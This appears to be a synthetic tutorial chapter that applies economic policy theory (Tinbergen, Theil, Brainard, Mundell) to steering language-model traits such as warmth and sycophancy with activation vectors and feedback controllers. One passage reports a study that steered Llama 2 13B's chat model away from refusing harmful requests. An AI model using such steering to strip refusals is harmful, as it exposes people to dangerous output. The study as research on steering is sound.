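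In the invented example, suppose a developer can turn the instruction "be warm" on or off and can apply the sycophancy vector at any strength. The vector adds 5 points of warmth and 9 of sycophancy per unit. The reachable outcomes form two parallel lines, one with the instruction and one without. With sycophancy unchanged, the only possible gains in warmth are 0 and 7.6 points, so the target of 10 is out of reach. Adding the instruction to correct mistakes gives two more lines. With both instructions on and the vector at +0.8, warmth rises by 10 points and sycophancy falls by 2.8, provided that the vector's effects add to those of the prompt. The sycophancy vector helps even though the assistant must not become more sycophantic, because the correction instruction removes more sycophancy than necessary and the vector adds warmth while restoring only part of it.

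## Trade-off frontiers when instruments are few or uncertain

With only the warmth vector, no setting adds ten points of warmth without changing sycophancy, so the policy is inconsistent in Tinbergen's terms. Acocella and colleagues explain that the economist Henri Theil replaced fixed targets with a loss function, a formula that combines the misses on all the targets into one number to minimize. A best setting then exists even when there are fewer instruments than targets.

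### Theil's loss function

Theil, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, describes the problem as maximizing a quadratic preference function under a linear constraint. Minimizing a quadratic loss is the same problem with the sign reversed:

L = (y − y\*)ᵀW(y − y\*) + uᵀRu

The matrix W holds the weights. In the simplest case it has one weight per target on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first term is a weighted sum of squared misses. A miss of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1. The matrix R penalizes use of the instruments, since a government may care about the tax rate itself and not only about its effects. Acocella and colleagues credit Theil with this addition too. For steering, R can represent the damage that strong edits do to the text.

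To find the best settings, write g for the desired change y\* − y₀ and replace y with y₀ + Bu:

L = (Bu − g)ᵀW(Bu − g) + uᵀRu

At the minimum, a small change in any setting leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative is zero:

2BᵀW(Bu − g) + 2Ru = 0

Collecting the terms in u gives (BᵀWB + R)u = BᵀWg, and therefore

u = (BᵀWB + R)⁻¹BᵀW(y\* − y₀)

The product BᵀW(y\* − y₀) measures how much each instrument helps close the weighted gaps. BᵀWB measures the strength and overlap of the instruments' effects, so that two similar vectors are not both used to close the same gap.

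The inverse exists if every change in the settings either moves a target with a positive weight or is penalized by R. Without R, the instruments must have independent effects on the weighted targets, which is impossible when their vectors are collinear or when there are more instruments than targets. Even a tiny penalty on each instrument fixes this by selecting the settings with the smallest penalty among those that work equally well. For the warmth, sycophancy and tact vectors from the earlier example, a tiny equal penalty on all three gives strengths of about 0.67, −0.17 and 0.83.

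### The frontier with one vector

Suppose the developer has only the warmth vector, with effects of 10 and 6, and ignores the cost of steering. If a squared point of warmth has weight 1 and a squared point of sycophancy has weight w, the formula reduces to

u = 100 / (100 + 36w)

| Weight on sycophancy | Strength | Change in warmth | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
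| 4 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The outcomes for strengths between 0 and 1 form the trade-off frontier, where the developer can get closer to the warmth target only by moving further from the sycophancy target. Strengths outside this range make both misses larger. Changing the weights changes which point on the frontier is best but not the frontier's slope, so the ratio of sycophancy to warmth is 0.6 in every row.

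Few developers could say in advance whether sycophancy deserves a weight of 1 or 4. It is easier to draw the whole frontier and pick a point on it. Economists present the choice between stable output and stable inflation the same way. *Policy Rules for Open Economies* (1998) calls a rule efficient if it is the best for some set of weights, and treats this as equivalent to lying on the frontier.

That equivalence can fail when the instruments are prompts. Suppose three prompts have squared misses on warmth and sycophancy of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). The middle prompt is on the frontier, since neither of the others beats it on both targets. But minimizing a weighted sum of the misses never selects it, because one of the other two always has a lower sum. A developer can find it by capping one miss at, say, 7 and minimizing the other.

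### A second vector, and limits on strength

Adding the sycophancy vector removes the conflict. B is now square and invertible, and if steering carries no penalty, the weights cancel, leaving u = B⁻¹(y\* − y₀). This is the earlier solution of 1.5 and −1, which hits both targets, so the frontier shrinks to a single point.

Limits on strength bring back the conflict between the two targets. If both strengths must stay between −2 and 2 and the goal is 15 points of warmth, the exact solution of 2.25 and −1.5 is not allowed. The developer's best option is to set the warmth vector to 2 and choose the other strength according to the weight placed on sycophancy. Weights of 0.25, 1 and 4 give changes in warmth and sycophancy of (14.3, 1.7), (13.7, 0.7) and (13.5, 0.2). This frontier is much better than the one with a single vector, but the developer still has to trade warmth against sycophancy.

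A penalty on strength has a similar effect, which is especially large when the vectors are nearly collinear. Return to the goal of ten points of warmth and no added sycophancy, with equal weights on the targets, and add a penalty equal to the square of each vector's strength. With the original effects, the best outcome is 9.7 points of warmth and 0.3 of sycophancy. If the sycophancy vector adds 3.2 points of sycophancy instead of 9, the best outcome is 7.3 points of warmth and 4.3 of sycophancy, which is almost what the warmth vector achieves alone. Strengths of 16 and −30 would still hit both targets exactly, but the penalty would be 1,156, while the loss without steering is only 100.

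The cost matrix R can be based on measured damage. If the columns of V are the steering vectors, the total edit is Vu, and the damage measure of Nguyen and colleagues becomes uᵀVᵀΣVu. A developer who trusts that measure can set R to a multiple of VᵀΣV. Choosing the multiple is still a judgment about how much damage to accept for a point of warmth.

### When the effects are uncertain

So far we have assumed that the developer knows B exactly. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) studied how policymakers should act when the instruments' effects are uncertain. The usual conclusion is that they should work out the best policy as if the effects were certain, then adjust the instruments by less than that policy requires.

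Suppose the goal is ten points of warmth, and a vector adds 10 points per unit on average with a standard deviation of 5. The expected squared miss is the square of the average miss plus the variance, a split that Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, uses to explain Brainard's result:

(10 − 10u)² + 25u²

At strength 1, the average miss is zero and the variance is 25. Reducing the strength to 0.8 leaves an average miss of 2 points, which adds 4 when squared, but cuts the variance to 16. The total of 20 is the lowest possible. In general, the best strength is 1/(1 + v²) of full strength, where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, points out that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Even if the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the best response is half of the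 full one.

For steering, the standard deviation combines error in the estimated average effect with real variation between prompts. More test replies would reduce only the error. Both matter if the developer wants every conversation to come out close to the target. A developer who cares only about average warmth over all conversations can ignore the variation between prompts and steer at full strength. For a therapy assistant, aiming to get every conversation close to the target seems more appropriate, since an overly cold reply to one patient does not make up for an overly warm reply to another.

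#### Uncertainty as a cost

Bahaj and Foulis (2016), in *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, combine Theil's cost with Brainard's uncertainty for a regulator who uses one instrument, such as a capital requirement for banks, to make the financial system more stable. If the desired change is g, the instrument's mean effect is b with variance σ², and λ is the price of using it, their formula (with the cost-free setting at zero) is

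u = bg / (b² + σ² + λ)

Uncertainty acts like an extra penalty on using the instrument, because the variance is added to the existing penalty. With several instruments, uncertainty adds a matrix S to R in Theil's formula. If W is diagonal, each entry of S is the covariance between two instruments' effects on a target, weighted and summed over the targets.

Uncertainty about the effects brings back a compromise even with two instruments for two targets. Suppose each of the four effects in the original warmth and sycophancy table has an independent standard deviation of 2, and both targets have weight 1. The exact solution of 1.5 and −1 then has an expected loss of 26. Settings of 1.11 and −0.57 minimize the expected loss at 17.9, adding 8.2 points of warmth and 1.5 of sycophancy on average. In the nearly collinear version, the same uncertainty gives the exact settings of 16 and −30 an expected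 loss of 9,248, compared with 100 for not steering.

Uncertainty about the starting point, by contrast, does not change the best setting. A developer may not know exactly how sycophantic the unsteered model is, but this adds the same amount to the expected loss at every steering strength. Economists call this result certainty equivalence. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes a version for multi-year plans, in which a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its expected value makes the same first-year decision as one who accounts for the uncertainty.

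#### More instruments than targets

When effects are certain, one instrument is enough for one target. Brainard found that when effects are uncertain, the best policy generally uses all the instruments. Suppose the developer has two warmth vectors with independent errors, each with a mean effect of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. At the best strength, 0.44 for each, they add 8.9 points together on average, and the expected loss falls from 20 with one vector to 11.1. With four such vectors it would be 5.9. The loss falls because when one vector does less than expected, another may do more, much as gains on one investment may offset losses on another.

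The benefit depends on how the errors are related:

| Correlation between the errors | Strength of each vector | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.47 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 15.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 20.0 |

If the errors of two warmth vectors have a correlation of 1, both vectors fall short on the same prompts, and using both is no better than using one. The errors are probably strongly correlated when the vectors are built from the same examples or act through the same internal quantity. Combining a warmth vector with a warmth instruction in the prompt might work better than combining two vectors, but nobody seems to have measured this.

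Williams analyzes a case in which the second instrument doesn't help until the first reaches its limit. A central bank can lower interest rates or buy bonds. In his model both affect the economy through the same channel, so bond purchases carry all the uncertainty about the effect of rate cuts, plus some of their own. The best policy therefore uses only interest rates until they reach zero, then makes up part of the remaining shortfall with bond purchases. This case is an exception to Brainard's result, which holds in general but not for every pattern of correlation between the instruments' effects.

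The steering version would be a main warmth vector and a less predictable one that works through it. If the main vector's best strength is 0.8 but the text breaks down above 0.5, the shortfall is 0.3. Suppose the second vector has the same average effect per unit as the first, but with an extra uncertainty factor whose standard deviation is half its mean. Its best strength is then 0.3/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.24. If the main vector could safely reach 0.8, the second should stay at zero.

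#### When caution is the wrong response

Brainard's rule can also reverse. Martin shows that a policymaker should act more strongly if the instrument tends to work best when the problem is worst. Suppose the warmth gap also varies between prompts, with a mean of 10 and a covariance of 40 with the vector's effect. The best strength is then (100 + 40)/125, or 1.12, instead of 0.8. Gated methods such as ORBIT are designed to create this pattern by making larger edits where the model is further from the trait. Martin reports that studies of US and British monetary policy found little sign of such a reversal, but a study of Australian policy found one.

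Bahaj and Foulis give other reasons for acting strongly. A very harmful outcome on one side of the target can justify overshooting in the other direction. This could apply to a developer who fears missed refusals of dangerous requests far more than needless refusals, a asymmetry that a squared loss doesn't capture. They also note that policymakers learn what an instrument does by using it. A central bank has to learn this on a real economy, but an operator can run thousands of test conversations before any patient uses the assistant, so uncertainty about average effects is a weaker reason for the operator to be cautious.

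### What strength costs in helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* how a frontier changes as an operator increases the strength of a single steering vector. They define alignment as the probability of a reply that shows the desired behavior minus the probability of one that shows the opposite, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

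For alignment, they assume that the edit separates good answers from bad ones in the model's last layer. If A₀ is the starting alignment, r is the strength and c is a constant that depends on the model and the vector, then

alignment ≥ tanh(cr + arctanh(A₀))

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises almost in a straight line through the middle and levels off at 1.

For helpfulness, they assume that the edit randomly raises the scores of some wrong answers to unrelated questions and lowers those of others. Raising a score by x multiplies that answer's odds by eˣ, and lowering it by x multiplies them by e⁻ˣ. For small x, these two factors average about 1 + x²/2, so wrong answers gain on average. Since x is proportional to the edit's strength, the loss in helpfulness grows with the square of that strength.

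For example, take a starting alignment of −0.5, a 60% chance of a correct answer, c = 0.5 and x = 0.4r. The last column leaves out two constants that loosen the bound:

| Strength | Alignment, at least | Chance of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 60% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 33% |

The first unit of strength buys a lot of alignment for very little helpfulness, and later units are a worse bargain.

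Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model toward refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. At a steering strength of 2.5, the behavior changed sign in every case, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only moderately. Coding ability also peaked near zero strength. The results matched the theory's predicted shapes better than its numbers, since fitting the curves required values of c between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements gave 0.1 to 0.4.

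The alignment bound cannot hold at every steering strength in practice, because it never decreases as strength increases. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that across 50 behaviors, trait expression rose with strength and then fell.

For a developer worried about sycophancy, the assumption of random side effects is the bigger limitation. It seems reasonable for questions about medical genetics, which are unrelated to harmful requests. But a warmth vector that raises sycophancy on most prompts has a systematic effect, which at first grows in proportion to steering strength. In the invented example, the first tenth of a unit raises sycophancy by 0.6 points. Gentle steering can therefore preserve general knowledge while still shifting the traits most closely tied to the target.

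### Choosing the edit that disturbs the output least

The frontier also depends on which direction the operator uses. Picozzi's method, described earlier, picks the edit that reaches the target with the least change in next-token probabilities. For one target, this is Theil's solution when every direction in activation space is an instrument, the cost matrix comes from the measure of output change, and the weight on the target is so large that the edit reaches it exactly. Doubling the change in the target quadruples the measured output change, as in Wolf and colleagues' bound.

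The method helps because some directions affect the output far more than others. The edit avoids directions that change the output a lot for little gain on the target. If all directions mattered equally, it would be the same as the shortest edit. Picozzi used the unsteered model to predict the method's advantage over the shortest edit, then compared the prediction with 3,515 measurements on 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. For larger edits, the measured advantage fell to about three-quarters of the prediction.

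On small instruction-tuned models, at equal changes in the target, the method changed the rest of the output much less than the shortest edit did:

| Target | Reduction in off-target change |
|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | 8 to 74 times |
| Preferring true statements about capital cities | 30 to 190 times |
| Writing style | 4 to 550 times |

These figures come from edits computed separately for each prompt. A developer would normally want one vector for all conversations, and the advantage there was smaller. Picozzi tested this by computing an edit from four prompts and applying it to eight new ones. The target still moved in the right direction on average in all 24 settings, but the disturbance on a set of reference texts was only about 3 to 6 times lower. That test used base models and a different measure, so the results are not strictly comparable.

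Part of the advantage also comes from the choice of metric, because the method minimizes change in next-token probabilities and Picozzi scores it by the same kind of change. A developer would still have to check whether judged warmth and sycophancy improve.

The method handles several targets by taking a weighted sum of their directions. In tests on instruction-tuned models, the combined edits had smaller off-target effects than the shortest edits at every mix of weights Picozzi tried. A developer could protect sycophancy more directly by including the change in sycophancy among the conditions the edit must satisfy, as in the earlier formula for several readings.

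### Limits of the model and limits of the method

A measured frontier shows what one method achieved, which may fall short of what a better method could achieve on the same model. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) gives an example with a small neural network that finds its way through a grid. Two routes lead to the goal, and the network took the upper one 43% of the time. Steering with a difference of means left this at 41%, while retraining raised it to 86%. The paper's own method, which adds one fixed edit as difference-of-means steering does, raised it to 82%.

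The difference of means failed because the network receives the same input where the routes split, whichever way it then goes, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. Averaging over the whole journey gives a nonzero vector, but that vector reflects where the network ended up rather than what made it turn. Poupart and colleagues instead calculate which change in the activations would have made the rewarded moves more likely. Language models are less prone to this failure because the activations in a reply depend on the words already written. Still, a vector built from finished warm replies could partly capture the consequences of being warm, such as longer text.

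They also built separate edits for three chess tactics and added them to a network that imitates human players. With all three active, the average gain was 0.80, about twice the 0.40 that each edit achieved on its own tactic alone. In every combination, the gain on each tactic was at least 1.5 times what its edit achieved alone. Three other methods, including ordinary retraining, gave similar results, which suggests that the targets themselves are compatible. That is plausible, since all three tactics reward finding the strongest move. Each edit had a size limit, but their sum did not, so some of the extra gain may come from changing the network more.

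In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) kept the steering vectors fixed and trained gates that adjust each vector's strength to the current activation and to the other vectors. This beat constant strengths and four other methods, including prompts, and preserved general knowledge better. In language models too, then, constant strengths fell short of what the same vectors could do.

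Noise can make a frontier look better than it is. If a developer tries many settings and keeps the best, some of those will have scored well by luck. Raj guarded against this by choosing the strengths on one set of questions and testing them unchanged on another. A setting passed if it still clearly changed the behavior and if, with 95% confidence, accuracy on each of three benchmarks fell by no more than the allowed amount. Only 37.5% of the settings passed when the allowed loss was 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

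The low rate at 1 point may be due to the small benchmarks, which had at most 1,500 test questions each, rather than to edits that did more harm than expected. An edit that changed 3% of the answers, as often for better as for worse, would do no net harm but would pass all three benchmarks less than half the time. A developer who wants to guarantee a loss below 1 point needs many more questions.

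Raj's frontier also leaves out some options. He chose each layer only for its effect on the behavior, then looked for a strength that protected the benchmarks. Another layer might have had a slightly weaker effect on the behavior but lowered benchmark scores much less. He did check that the behavior directions beat both random directions of the same length and directions that changed the rest of the output by the same amount. That rules out the possibility that any large enough push would have produced the gains, but it does not show that the chosen directions were the best available.

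A developer should compare two methods at the same level of one target. Suppose one method adds 8 points of warmth and 4 of sycophancy, and another adds 5 and 2. Neither is better on both targets. If the first method's effects are proportional to its strength, turning it down until it adds 5 points of warmth would leave 2.5 points of added sycophancy, so the second method is slightly better at that level of warmth.

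Showing that the model itself sets the limit is harder, because it requires ruling out methods nobody has tried. The developer can first check whether the two measures are compatible. If nobody can write a reply that scores well on both, as with Yap's autonomy and deference scores, no steering method will help. If such replies exist, the developer can sample repeatedly from the unsteered model, as Chang and colleagues did. If even 2% of the samples meet both targets, the steering method sets the limit.

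If the samples contain no such replies, the next step is to try a different kind of instrument, such as another layer, an added prompt instruction or retraining. If several methods agree, that is some evidence of a limit in the model, though weaker evidence if they all learned from the same examples. But in retraining experiments by Shi and colleagues, mixed-tone examples made Llama both more empathetic and less sycophantic, so the original model had not reached its limit on either.

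## Coordinating several instruments and several controllers

In the warmth and sycophancy example, strengths of 1.5 and −1 hit both targets, but a developer has to know all four effects to calculate those strengths. Suppose one team adjusts one vector and looks only at warmth, while another adjusts the other and looks only at sycophancy. Whether they arrive at 1.5 and −1 depends on which team adjusts which vector. Mundell (1962) worked out this problem for governments in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*. He points out that Tinbergen's rule determines only whether a solution exists, and that separate adjustments may never reach it.

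### Mundell's pairing rule

Mundell considers a country that keeps its exchange rate fixed and does not restrict trade. Its two targets are internal balance, where demand is just high enough for full employment, and external balance, where payments to other countries equal payments from them, counting trade and investment together. The two instruments are the interest rate (monetary policy) and the government's budget surplus (fiscal policy).

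Fiscal and monetary policy both change how much people spend, and people who spend more also import more. If that were their only effect, the two instruments would be collinear, like Tobin's two policies. But a higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so monetary policy has a larger effect on external balance than fiscal policy with the same effect on spending.

Suppose the country has full employment but pays more abroad than it receives. If the finance ministry is responsible for external balance, it raises taxes. People then import less and the deficit closes, but some of them lose their jobs. The central bank, responsible for employment, cuts the interest rate until spending returns to its original level. Imports rise again and the lower rate drives capital abroad, so the deficit ends up larger than it was at the start, and it grows with each further round.

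With the responsibilities exchanged, the central bank raises the interest rate to close the deficit, and the ministry cuts taxes to restore employment. Spending and imports return to their old levels, but the higher rate keeps attracting capital, so the remaining deficit is smaller than the original. Repeating the two steps brings the country to both targets.

Mundell's general rule is to pair each policy with the objective on which it has the most influence. This wording is a little misleading, because he compares ratios of effects in his proof. Suppose a warmth vector adds 10 points of warmth and 8 of sycophancy per unit, and a sycophancy vector adds 2 and 4. The warmth vector has more influence on both traits, but it should still be used to correct warmth, and the sycophancy vector to correct sycophancy. This is because the ratio of the effect on warmth to the effect on sycophancy is 1.25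 for the warmth vector and 0.5 for the sycophancy vector.

### How fast the errors shrink

In the original example, each unit of the warmth vector adds 10 points of warmth and 6 of sycophancy, and each unit of the sycophancy vector adds 5 points of warmth and 9 of sycophancy. The goal is to add 10 points of warmth without changing sycophancy. The first team sets the warmth vector to 1, which reaches the warmth target but adds 6 points of sycophancy. The second team removes those 6 points by setting the sycophancy vector to −0.67, which also removes 3.3 points of warmth. After one round, warmth is 3.3 points below its target, compared with 10 at the start.

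To get the general ratio, write the entries of the effect matrix as b₁₁ = 10, b₁₂ = 5, b₂₁ = 6 and b₂₂ = 9. If warmth is e points too low and sycophancy is on target, the first team raises its vector by e/b₁₁. This adds b₂₁e/b₁₁ points of sycophancy. The second team then lowers its vector by b₂₁e/(b₁₁b₂₂), and warmth falls by b₁₂ times that amount. The new miss is re, where

r = b₁₂b₂₁ / (b₁₁b₂₂) = 30/90 = 1/3

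Swapping the vectors turns the ratio upside down, so the miss triples:

| Round | Warmth vector | Sycophancy vector | Warmth still missing | Warmth vector, swapped | Sycophancy vector, swapped | Warmth still missing, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 3.3 | −3 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.89 | 1.1 | −12 | 8 | 90 |
| 3 | 1.44 | −0.96 | 0.4 | −39 | 26 | 270 |

The swapped teams move both vectors in the wrong direction from the start. Mundell found the same for a country with a deficit and unemployment. He also notes that his result does not depend on the policymakers taking turns. If both teams adjust at once, the misses shrink to a third every two rounds instead of every round.

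When the vectors are nearly collinear, adjusting them separately is very slow. If the sycophancy vector adds only 3.2 points of sycophancy per unit, r is 0.94, and cutting the miss from 10 points to 0.1 takes 72 rounds instead of 5. At 3 points per unit, r is 1, and the teams raise and lower their vectors forever without getting any closer to their targets.

In a real model, r can vary widely between pairs of traits. For Bhandari and colleagues' personality vectors on Llama 3 8B, assuming that effects are proportional and add up, r is about 0.05 for conscientiousness and extraversion and 0.73 for openness and agreeableness. At 0.73, the same hundredfold reduction would take 15 rounds.

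Engineers who run industrial processes face the same choice when they decide which valve should control which temperature. They use the relative gain array, which Edgar Bristol introduced in 1966. Each entry compares an instrument's effect on a target when the other instruments stay put with its effect when the other instruments hold the other targets fixed:

λᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ (B⁻¹)ⱼᵢ

The warmth vector alone adds 10 points of warmth per unit. If the second team keeps cancelling the sycophancy it adds, only 6.7 of those points remain, so the entry is 10/6.7, or 1.5. The sycophancy vector alone adds 5 points of warmth and 9 points of sycophancy. If the warmth vector is used to cancel that sycophancy, warmth falls by 10 points on balance, so the entry is 5/−10, or −0.5. The negative sign explains the tripling, because a team that raises the sycophancy vector to add warmth ends up reducing warmth once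 the other team has responded.

The usual advice is to choose pairings whose entries in the array are positive and close to 1. With two instruments and two targets, the entry for a pairing is 1/(1 − r), so it is 16 for the version with 3.2. The array is easier to interpret than the condition number because it doesn't change with the units of a score or a vector.

However, the array does not show whether an instrument is weak. On Llama 2, Ogasawara and colleagues' warmth vector was far too weak to make up for the warmth lost by subtracting the sycophancy vector. Yet their single-vector results for warmth and sycophancy give an entry of about 0.9, which looks nearly ideal.

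Solving for all the settings jointly doesn't require pairing each vector with a target, and it takes one step if the measured effects are correct. It also works fairly well when they contain errors. If the sycophancy vector really adds 10 points of sycophancy instead of 9, the settings 1.5 and −1 leave sycophancy one point too low. Measuring this error and solving again with the same incorrect matrix reduces it to a sixth of a point. Adjusting each setting separately requires each team to know only its own vector's effect on its own target, but a developer who has already measured the whole effect matrix has little reason to choose it over the joint solution.

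### Reaching a target without holding it

So far each setting has had its whole effect at once. If effects carry over from one step to the next, a single instrument may reach several targets by changing over time. Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, applied this idea from control engineering to Tinbergen's problem. For n targets and one instrument, write

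x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

where x lists the targets' distances from their starting values, A describes how they carry over and influence one another, b lists the instrument's direct effects and u is its setting. Preston works in continuous time, but the test is the same: the instrument can move the targets from any starting point to any other if the matrix [b, Ab, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b] has rank n.

In an invented example, a developer has only the warmth vector, which adds 10 points of warmth and 6 of sycophancy per unit on each turn of a conversation. Because the earlier replies remain in view, half of any change in warmth carries over to the next turn, and 80% of any change in sycophancy does. Strengths of −3.3 on the first turn and 2.7 on the second then reach the old goal:

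| After turn | Strength | Warmth | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.3 | −33 | −20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 10 | 0 |

The method works because sycophancy fades more slowly than warmth. The cold first reply leaves a lasting reduction in sycophancy, which the second reply cancels. If both traits carried over at the same rate, sycophancy would always be 0.6 times warmth, and no sequence of replies would help. More generally, Preston states that one instrument cannot control two targets if b is an eigenvector of A, meaning that A only stretches or shrinks b.

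An instrument can affect a target indirectly, through another target. In Preston's example with internal and external balance, the only instrument acts directly on one of them, but it can still steer both if that one influences the other.

On the third turn, the developer can't hold both targets. Keeping warmth at 10 takes a strength of 0.5, which adds 3 points of sycophancy, and keeping sycophancy at 0 means switching the vector off, which lets warmth fall to 5. At a constant strength, sycophancy settles at 1.5 times warmth. So one instrument can reach any point on the plane but can hold only the points on one line. Holding any chosen pair of values takes a second instrument, as Tinbergen's count requires. Masanao Aoki extended the count to targets that must follow a chosen path from step to step, which also takes at least as many instruments as targets.

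Buiter and Gersovitz (1981), in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, argue that reaching a state may be worthwhile even if a government cannot maintain it. This is plausible for a government that has to meet a condition by a certain date, but less plausible for a therapy assistant, because the patient would first receive a reply 33 points colder than usual.

With more steps, the steering at each step can be weaker. Over three turns, strengths of about −1.9, −0.9 and 1.9 reach the same goal and stay within the earlier limit of 2. Preston likewise warns that a government that wants to reach its targets quickly must use its instruments more heavily.

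### What counts as a step in a language model

The most natural step is a layer. Only the last layer's output determines the next token, so the model has to reach the desired state only once per token, and the objection about holding that state no longer applies. The operator can repeat the same sequence of edits for the next token. But the columns of the matrix [b, Ab, …] are then the effects of one vector added at different layers, each with its own strength. By the definition used here, those are separate instruments, so Tinbergen's count still applies. If the layers in between change the vector only a little, these instruments will be nearly collinear.

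Tokens are a worse fit because a judge scores warmth over a whole reply, and a reply with three cold sentences and a kind last one is not warm overall. The model also picks tokens partly at random, and each new token adds to the context available to later tokens, so the state keeps growing.

When each step is a conversation turn, as in the GenCtrl experiments, the state includes a person. A patient who gets a cold reply may answer differently or leave, and no fixed matrix A describes that reaction.

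Robots suit the theory better, since their steps are real moments in time and a sensor can measure the target. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In one task, the target is twice the initial height. At each step, the method measures the gap between the current height and the target, then adjusts the strengths of selected neurons. Earlier work used constant strengths, which often made the robot fail its task because they didn't change with its surroundings. Although each neuron has its own strength, the method steers toward one target value at a time.

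### Feedback and optimal control

Ordinary steering is open-loop: the operator chooses the edit in advance. Closed-loop steering measures the current state and corrects the error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as time steps and borrow the PID controller, a standard device for keeping machines at a set value. If r(k) is the average gap at layer k between activations on desired and undesired examples, the edit at that layer is

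u(k) = Kₚr(k) + Kᵢ Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1))

The first term is ordinary difference-of-means steering. On its own, it tends to leave a constant error because each layer can disturb the activations again. The second term adds up the gaps from earlier layers, so the correction grows if they persist. This removes much of the constant error but can overshoot. The third term damps the overshoot by responding to how fast the gap is changing.

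On Gemma 2 2B, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the best earlier method. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the share from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21%. The differences between methods are not large compared with the variation between runs. The other main experiments, on refusals and the style of generated images, each steered one behavior.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this PID method is effectively open-loop. It computes its edits beforehand from averages, so it can't respond to the reply that the model is actually writing. Their own method measures the current activation z at every layer and applies

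u = (β\* − v · z) Kv

where v is the behavior's direction, β\* is the desired reading and K is a matrix computed in advance. If K changed nothing, this would be the formula that Ogasawara and colleagues use to set a trait, applied at every layer. K takes account of what the later layers will do with the edit. It comes from minimizing Theil's loss function, summed over all the layers.

The calculation assumes that each layer acts almost linearly and in much the same way for different inputs. On Gemma 2 2B, a similarity score (1 is perfect agreement) reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in the middle layers even for prompts on the same subject. The measured activations should therefore matter a good deal, since they let the controller correct errors in its forecast.

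The method reduced toxicity on Llama 3 8B from 5.14% to 0.12%, compared with 0.70% for the PID method in the same test. The method did more harm to other abilities when the aim was truthfulness. On Qwen2.5 32B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. On Qwen2.5 14B, that accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. Feedback protects only what the controller measures, and general knowledge was not among its targets.

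Skifstad and colleagues did try two targets at once, in a demonstration on Llama 3 8B. They prompted the model with "Once upon a time" and steered it toward both football and church, with a separate error signal for each and one shared strength setting:

| Strength setting | Stories about football | Stories about church |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 47% |
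| 2.5 | 90% | 62% |

Both topics became more common, but a shared setting is only one instrument, and this is the easy case because the goal is to increase both. The experiment doesn't show whether the method could make church more common without changing how often football appears. One of the sample stories also breaks down into a long string of adverbs.

Running one controller per trait, each with its own error signal, brings back Mundell's problem. Suppose each pair of three trait directions has a cosine of 0.7, all three readings are 1 too low, and each controller corrects its own reading in full. Every reading then rises by 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4 and overshoots by 1.4. If these readings carry over unchanged to the next layer, the controllers there overshoot in the other direction by nearly 2. The errors would shrink if there were only two traits, or if the three controllers acted one at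 a time. A joint correction using the matrix of cosines would correct all three readings at once.

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, applied the method to robot models that predict both the next movement and what the camera will see. The goal was to help the models cope with a moved camera, a shifted gripper or a noisy image. The controller first compresses the activations to a few dimensions, then tracks a single desired reading at each layer. It worked on models whose activations clearly separated clean inputs from disturbed ones. The separation was weak in a third model, and the researchers correctly predicted that steering would do little there. A developer could run the same quick check on warmth before building a controller.

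The most relevant test of coordination in language models uses gates instead of setpoints. Gurgurov and colleagues steered nine models toward a language and a behavior at the same time, in 126 combinations. Their gates, which take the other vectors into account, did better than combinations of gates trained separately. This suggests that joint adjustment helps even when each gate already responds to context. But the gates are designed to raise or lower a trait, so the result does not show that they could hold sycophancy at a fixed value.

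### When the controllers disagree

The two teams in the example shared one goal, but the people who steer a model often want different things. A developer may add steering vectors, while an operator running a therapy service writes the system prompt and a user writes the messages. Acocella and colleagues analyze this kind of conflict, for example between a central bank and a trade union that want different values for the same variable.

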